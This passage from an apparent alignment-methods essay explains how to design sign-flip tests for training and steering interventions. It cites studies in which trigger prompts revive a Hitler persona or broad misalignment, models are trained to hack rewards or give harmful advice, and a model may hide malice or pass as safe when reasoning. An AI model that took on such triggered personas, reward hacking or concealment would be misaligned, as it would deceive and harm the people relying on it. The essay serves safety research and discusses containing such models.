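Experimenters can also leave the training text unchanged and reverse a prompt after training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conditional misalignment*, a study of inoculation prompting, in which developers who must train on bad examples add a prompt that accounts for the bad behaviour. The model should then associate the behaviour with the prompt and behave well without it.

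One test used 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. Without inoculation, a model trained on this mixture said it was Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in that format. For the inoculation, the researchers trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They excluded one copy in which the inoculation failed. Most of the others rarely or never claimed to be Hitler when they had no system prompt, but they did so almost every time when the training prompt was restored.

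The researchers then tried prompts with other meanings, keeping the formatting instruction. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought back the Hitler persona at a substantial rate, although it forbids what the training prompt asked for. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did too, as did some unrelated prompts that shared only a few words with the original. The models seem to have tied the persona to the prompt's wording more than to its meaning.

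With the "be funny" prompt, some copies never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. With a second inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known person from the 20th century might, only prompts very close to it brought back the persona. Dubiński and colleagues present the two cases as examples of what can happen, not as a general rule.

Shared words may not even be necessary. In another test, the researchers trained models on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterwards, harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also caused broad misbehaviour. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code. Perhaps the presence of a system prompt that describes the assistant was enough of a cue.

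Opposite prompts sometimes fail to trigger the behaviour. The team also trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, under a prompt that told it to, and then tested it for misbehaviour on unrelated questions. When the wrong answers came from GPT-4.1 itself, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the training prompt and never under a prompt about giving "right answers". When the wrong answers came from another model, Qwen3-32B, the rate under the training prompt was 21.6%. One plausible reason is that GPT-4.1's own answers were already what it would write under that prompt, so training had less to change and linked the behaviour less strongly to the prompt's words.

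Putting the explanation in documents instead of the prompt doesn't seem to work as well. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that reversed the usual judgement of reward hacking, presenting it as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. This did not prevent emergent misalignment when the model was then trained to hack rewards.

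### When the inverse was never learned

Negation neglect can make a sign-flip test give the wrong answer even if the experimenter measures everything correctly. Suppose documents about honesty change a model's behaviour by c through their content and by g through everything else, such as extra training on fluent text. The negated documents have the same g, but teach a fraction λ of the original content. If the negation works perfectly, λ is −1. If the model ignores it completely, λ is 1. Then

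content-dependent part = c(1 − λ) / 2

shared part = g + c(1 + λ) / 2

If the model learns the negation perfectly, the test correctly gives c for the content-dependent part and g for the shared part. If the model ignores the negation completely, the test gives zero for the content-dependent part and g + c for the shared part, so it attributes the whole effect of the content to the procedure.

In *Negation Neglect*, the warned documents produced 86.1 of the 89.9 points that the unwarned ones did, which gives a λ of about 0.96 for beliefs. If behaviour changed in proportion to belief, a sign-flip test with such documents would detect only about 2% of the content's real effect. A supporter of the placebo view would see two opposite texts produce the same benefit, even though the model had learned the same thing from both.

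Opposite text can also fail in a milder way. The model trained on misaligned AI stories ended up close to guessing, which corresponds to a λ near zero and puts half of the content's effect in the shared part. The malicious character in the constitution experiments raises a similar doubt, because its good scores may mean the model had learned to hide its malice.

A manipulation check can catch these failures only if it tests what the model learned, without the training text in the prompt. Testing for a claim requires questions whose answers depend on whether the claim is true. Testing for a behaviour requires observing what the model does, because a model can write "DO NOT USE" above the code and still supply the code.

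## How to design a sign-flip test that can be interpreted

Many of the experiments above can't be interpreted clearly because the two signs differed in strength or starting point, or because nobody checked that the inverse took effect. Experimenters can prevent most of these problems by making the relevant choices before seeing any results.

### Write down the prediction first

The first step is to name the content, its inverse, the measure and the expected change in each direction. For an honesty vector, one might predict that adding it lowers a 40% lying rate by at least 10 percentage points and subtracting it raises the rate by at least 10.

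In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, each written as if by someone holding one of six beliefs about themselves. The beliefs formed three opposite pairs, and the researchers matched each behavioural test to a pair in advance. They predicted that models trained to believe they were incapable would answer "I don't know" more often than models trained to believe they were capable. This held in all five sets of trained models, by 6.8 to 15.8 percentage points. Contrary to prediction, models with positive beliefs accepted unfair divisions *more* often. Without a written prediction, the researchers could easily have explained that result afterwards as the generosity of a confident character.

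Experimenters should also choose the layer, strength and test questions using data separate from the final test. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, first tried seven kinds of question on a model trained on harmful medical advice. The share of aligned answers fell by about 18 points on questions about self-interested behaviour, one of the two kinds that moved most, and by 12 points on newly written questions about the same behaviour. Effects usually shrink somewhat on new questions when experimenters pick a measure because it moved.

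### Run five versions

| Run | Steering | Training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No vector | No extra training |
| Original | Add the honesty vector | Stories about honest AI |
| Inverse | Subtract the same vector | Stories about dishonest AI |
| Neutral control | Add a vector for an unrelated concept | Stories about gardening |
| Random control | Add many random vectors | The same stories with their words shuffled |

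For reward training, the random control is a reward assigned by coin flip. Shuffled text is a cruder control because it may damage the model's language, but it shows how much the training procedure changes the model by itself.

The versions should be as alike as possible apart from their content. For each prompt, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write replies from all six beliefs, plus a neutral reply, in a single call. In three models, even training on the neutral replies increased the rate of "worthy" answers to a questionnaire by 13.9 to 24.4 points. Training on the worthy belief increased it by a further 5.0 to 16.7 points. If the researchers had compared the models trained on the worthy belief only with the untrained models, they would have attributed both increases to the belief.

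A control can be well matched without being neutral. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of five misaligned models with a control trained on the same user prompts but with aligned answers. Those answers are closer to an inverse of the misaligned ones than to neutral content.

A sign-flip test needs more than one random vector for comparison because results vary widely between random vectors. *GEMS* (2026) measured how often steering made a chosen group of words more likely. The real vectors did so in about 77% of cases on average. Random vectors averaged 48% but ranged from 10% to 76%, so a single one could have looked almost as good as the real vectors or fallen far below chance. A real vector that was no better than random would beat 20 random vectors only 1 time in 21, but it would beat five, the number Gao and colleagues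 used, 1 time in 6.

Shuffled-label vectors can fail as a control, as they did for Yuan and Vlachos. *SteerCheck* (2026) also found that rescaled shuffled-label vectors can keep much of the real vector's direction, so experimenters should report how closely each shuffled-label vector aligns with the real one.

### Match the strength

For steering, a useful measure of strength is the relative activation change:

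ρ = size of (h′ − h) / size of h

Here h and h′ are the activations before and after steering. Some of the steering experiments above set their strength this way, as a fraction of activation length. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used ρ to compare two kinds of vector for switching a model from English to Chinese. At matched ρ, one kind succeeded 24.5% of the time and the other 11.2%. Matching coefficients instead would have mixed the effect of the vector's direction with the effect of the size of the change to the activation.

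Adding a vector to an activation and subtracting it from the same activation give the same ρ, but they can change the activation's angle by different amounts. For example, an activation of (6, 8) and a vector of (5, 0) give a ρ of 0.5 for both signs. Adding the vector gives (11, 8), which raises the cosine with the vector from 0.60 to 0.81. Subtracting it gives (1, 8), which lowers the cosine from 0.60 to 0.12, a change more than twice as large. The difference in angle matters because most language models rescale activations before using them, which removes much of the information about length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) makes the related point that the result of adding a fixed vector depends on the activation's initial length and alignment.

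Vectors with equal ρ may also disrupt the model by different amounts, because a model may be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. The strictest random controls in *How Far Can You Steer?* account for this by matching the real vector's disruption of unrelated text to within 10%. I would keep the coefficients equal and opposite for the main test and report how much each sign disrupts unrelated text. A second run, with disruption equal for both signs, can then show whether an asymmetry persists.

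For training, the equivalents are equal amounts of data, numbers of steps and text lengths. Kaplan trained on 6,000 medical questions with either correct or subtly harmful answers, keeping the questions and training settings the same. For a second test on financial advice, only risky answers were available, so another model wrote prudent ones of similar length and tone. Kaplan also trained on mixtures of correct and harmful medical advice, where the proportion of each works somewhat like a steering coefficient.

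Runs with the same number of training steps can still change the model by different amounts, since text the model gives low probability usually produces larger updates. Experimenters should therefore also measure how far each trained model's next-word probabilities have moved on unrelated text. Wu and colleagues stopped each run when it fit its own data best. This makes the runs more similar in how well they fit their data, but can leave them with different numbers of steps.

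### Check that the inverse took hold

A manipulation check can fail because of the setting it is run in. Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B after training in which 75% of the medical answers were harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions, and its self-interested behaviour was about the same as after training on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave harmful advice 42% of the time, and its rate of aligned answers on self-interest was 30 points lower. Testing only with reasoning on would have led someone to conclude that the harmful training had failed.

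The check should therefore use the main test's setting and at least one other where the content should be easier to detect. If the content appears only in an easier setting, the inverse instilled the content but didn't affect behaviour in the main test's setting, which is a different finding from a failed inverse.

Measuring activations is a weak substitute for checking behaviour. In Kaplan's experiment, training on correct advice shifted an internal measure of power-seeking, but the model's behaviour did not become less aligned. That shift was about twice as large as the additional shift caused by the harmful content.

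Experimenters also need to decide in advance what to do if the check fails. In *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a prompt meant to increase protective language in simulated groups reduced it to 0.74 times the baseline in GPT-4o-mini's Japanese condition. The paper reports these results and acknowledges that it can no longer explain how the prompt caused the differences between models. Keeping the data was right, but a sign-flip test provides no evidence about reversal if its inverse fails the check.

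### Measure quality separately

Srivastav shows why a behaviour score needs a separate measure of quality. Strong steering made a model respond to school science questions in Chinese every time, but none of its outputs contained a usable answer. With moderate steering, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 80.5%. Most of that drop came from badly formatted outputs, since 92.5% of the usable answers were correct.

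The quality tests should also measure abilities that were not used to choose the strength. *How Far Can You Steer?* chose strengths that limited losses on three standard benchmarks to 3 percentage points. Accuracy on a separate mathematics test still fell by 10 points on average at these strengths, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases.

The same experiment tested free-form answers, which a judge scored from 0 to 4 without knowing which version produced them. All three vectors in the table came from multiple-choice questions. I calculated the last two columns from the average scores.

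| Behaviour | Subtracted | Baseline | Added | Content-dependent part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | +0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | +0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0 | +0.22 |

Flipping the sign of the vector reversed the effect only for sycophancy. Adding and subtracting the hallucination vector both increased hallucination, which a multiple-choice test could easily miss. The comparison isn't a fully matched sign-flip test, because the experiment used a separately chosen strength for each direction.

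It also left out 12 of 288 sets of answers because at least one answer in the set never ended. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven with the refusal vector subtracted and five with the hallucination vector added. Dropping whole sets keeps the comparison balanced but removes the clearest cases of damage, so experimenters should report such failures for each version.

### How many answers?

If about half of the answers show the behaviour and the answers are independent, the rate in each version has a variance of 0.25/n, where n is the number of answers. For the original P, inverse N and baseline B, this gives

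variance of the content-dependent part = (0.25/n + 0.25/n) / 4 = 0.125/n

variance of the shared part = 0.125/n + 0.25/n = 0.375/n

With 400 answers per version, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points for the content-dependent part and 3.1 for the shared part. To have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% level, an effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 5 and 8.6 points respectively.

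The shared part is noisier than the content-dependent part because it includes the baseline at full weight and the original and inverse at half weight each. Another 400 baseline answers would reduce its standard error from 3.1 to 2.5 points. Splitting those 400 answers between the original and the inverse would reduce it only to 2.9, but would also reduce the content-dependent part's standard error from 1.8 to 1.4. Adding baseline answers is therefore better when the shared part matters most.

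#### Fifty answers to one question

These figures assume 400 different questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that repeated answers to one question reduce the randomness in the model's answers but not the luck involved in choosing the question. With Q questions and K answers to each, the variance of a rate is

(variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / Q

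In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Asking 400 questions once each gives a standard error of 2.5 points. Asking eight questions 50 times each also gives 400 answers, but with a standard error of 10.4 points.

Answers to reworded versions of the same question aren't fully independent either. Kaplan asked each question in six ways and found that the similarity between answers multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

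Every version should answer the same questions, so that differences in difficulty partly cancel. For each question, the experimenter calculates (P − N)/2 and (P + N)/2 − B, then finds the standard error of each across questions. In Miller's example, if each question is equally difficult for all three versions, pairing the results by question cuts both variances by a third. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this kind of paired analysis to more than two models.

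#### Training runs and models

Asking each model more questions can't remove the random variation between training runs. If repeated runs of the same training typically differ from their average by 3 points, using one run each for the original and inverse adds about 2.1 points of error to both parts of the effect. Kaplan found that some internal measurements differed between two training runs by up to about 20% of the full effect. Changing the test prompts changed them by only 1 to 3%, so error bars based on prompts alone would have been much too narrow.

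In Kaplan's experiment, the same unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so all the versions should run on the same server in the same session. Repeating the whole test on other model families shows whether the result is particular to one model.

### "No significant difference" needs a margin

Suppose the content-dependent part is 1 point, with a standard error of 1.8. It isn't significantly different from zero, but its 90% confidence interval runs from −1.9 to +3.9 points. The result rules out an effect of 5 points but not one of 3. Experimenters must state the largest effect they would consider unimportant before they can claim that the content has no important effect.

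Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, recommends two one-sided tests, one to show the difference is above the lower limit and one to show it is below the upper limit. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval to fall inside the margin. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found none with a margin stated in advance.

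For the content-dependent part, the number of answers needed per version is

n = 0.125 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / margin²

This gives an 80% chance of passing if the true effect is zero. A margin of 5 points requires about 430 answers per version, and a margin of 3 points about 1,190. Singh's formula uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, so each one-sided test has an 80% chance of passing, but the chance of passing both is only 60%. Singh's sample sizes are therefore about 28% too small for their stated purpose.

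The margin should be small compared with the original intervention's effect. If an honesty intervention lowers misbehaviour by only 6 points, a margin of 5 points would let us call nearly the whole effect unimportant.

Equal averages can also hide differences on individual questions. Singh found 145 comparisons in which two models had identical accuracy, and in 128 of them the models got different questions right. If an original and its inverse both lower misbehaviour to 20%, the experimenter should check whether the remaining misbehaviour occurs on the same prompts. If it doesn't, the two versions may work in different ways.

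### What medicine learned from sham operations

In a sham-controlled trial, some patients receive a procedure without the component that doctors are testing. For example, they might be sedated and have a tube inserted into an artery but not receive a stent. Tanboga (2026), in *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine*, explains that comparing these patients with those who receive the full procedure shows what the component adds to the care both groups share. Measuring the effect of the whole procedure requires a third group that receives usual care. The sham comparison also doesn't show that a placebo effect caused any improvement in the sham group, since those patients may have been recovering anyway or taking other treatments.

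In a sign-flip test, the neutral control resembles the sham and the baseline resembles usual care. The original's result minus the neutral control's estimates what the content adds, and the neutral control's result minus the baseline's estimates what the rest of the procedure does. But Tanboga warns that a procedure's components can interact, so these differences don't necessarily divide the effect into separate causes.

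Regression to the mean can make an ineffective intervention appear to work if the experimenter selects prompts because the model misbehaved on them. Medical trials have the same problem because they often recruit patients when their symptoms are unusually bad, and many would improve by the next measurement without treatment. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of misbehaving on each of 1,000 prompts. An experimenter keeps the roughly 300 prompts where it misbehaved and records a baseline of 100%. If the unchanged model answered those prompts again, it would misbehave on only about 90. An intervention with no effect would therefore appear to lower misbehaviour by about 70 points, and so would its inverse. Collecting new baseline answers after choosing the prompts prevents this.

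The ORBITA trial of stents also shows why a margin matters. Patients with stents could exercise 16.6 seconds longer than patients who had a sham procedure (95% confidence interval −8.9 to 42.0 seconds). The difference wasn't significant, but the interval included the 30-second benefit that the trial was designed to detect, so the trial didn't show that stents were no better than the sham.

A sham and an inverse can give different results. Suppose a model misbehaves 40% of the time at baseline and 20% after honesty training. If the rate stays at 40% after neutral training (the sham) but falls to 20% after dishonesty training (the inverse), the subject of honesty matters but its direction doesn't, perhaps because any discussion of honesty makes the model more careful. If the rate instead falls to 20% after neutral training but stays at 40% after dishonesty training, the honest content adds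 nothing to the procedure, but dishonest content can cancel the benefit. In each case, both controls are needed to reach the full conclusion.

### From the result to the next experiment

The table assumes that the original intervention aims to lower misbehaviour. "No change" means that the result falls within a margin set in advance.

| Result | Permitted conclusion | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
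| Original lowers it, inverse raises it, controls cause no change | The direction of the content matters | Test rival explanations of what the content is |
| Original, inverse and controls all lower it equally | The procedure is enough to produce the benefit | Remove parts of the procedure one at a time |
| Original and inverse lower it, controls cause no change | The subject or axis matters, but no effect of its sign has appeared | Read the outputs and try several strengths |
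| Original lowers it, inverse causes no change | The effect is one-sided in this setting | Start from a different baseline and use log-odds |
| Original raises it, inverse lowers it | The content matters, but its label or sign is wrong | Repeat on new questions with the corrected sign |
| The inverse fails its manipulation check | No conclusion about reversal | Build a better inverse |
| Quality collapses | No conclusion about the stated content | Reduce the strength |
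| The confidence interval extends beyond the margin on both sides | The test is inconclusive | Add questions or training runs |

The rows for failed checks and damaged quality take priority over the others, because a model that has stopped producing coherent text can give what looks like a perfect reversal.

### A successful inverse can be a misaligned model

If a safety intervention works through its content, successfully inverting it may produce a model that lies, seeks power or helps with crimes, and a better test may produce a more dangerous model. The 2019 reward bug produced such a model by accident while the researchers slept, so inverted training runs need limits that stop them automatically.

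Safety researchers already build such models deliberately and call them "model organisms". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares them to laboratory mice that are given diseases so that researchers can test treatments before using them on people. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, which made an early case for building model organisms, argued that researchers lacked strong evidence about the most worrying failures, such as models that deceive the people training them.

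Most tests don't need a powerful model, which is the main reply to the hazard. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports producing broad misalignment in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, where earlier work had used 32 billion, and the best of its models gave coherent answers 99% of the time. A model that small can show whether an intervention reverses but has little ability to cause harm. The result also means other people could easily make such models, so publishing the trained weights adds a risk that publishing the measurements doesn't.

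Experimenters can run an inverted model without internet access or real tools, restrict access to its weights and delete them after the test. Steering is easier to contain than training, because the inverse disappears when the experimenter stops subtracting the vector. Inverted weights also need clear labels. With reasoning switched on, Kaplan's model could pass for an ordinary one, so someone who tested an unlabelled copy might wrongly decide that it was safe.

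Harmless content is enough to test whether a training procedure transmits content. For example, researchers can train models to hold opposite beliefs about their competence without making them dangerous. The models that Wu and colleagues trained to believe they were incapable became less useful, but they still refused 94 to 100% of harmful requests.

Tests on small models can't answer every question, because some effects of reversed content appear only in larger models. Flipped labels, for example, had little effect on small models. Developers who want to know whether a safety method depends on its content in their most capable model may eventually have to test that model. They could start with temporary steering or a neutral control, and train a full inverse only if those leave an important question open and they can contain the resulting model.
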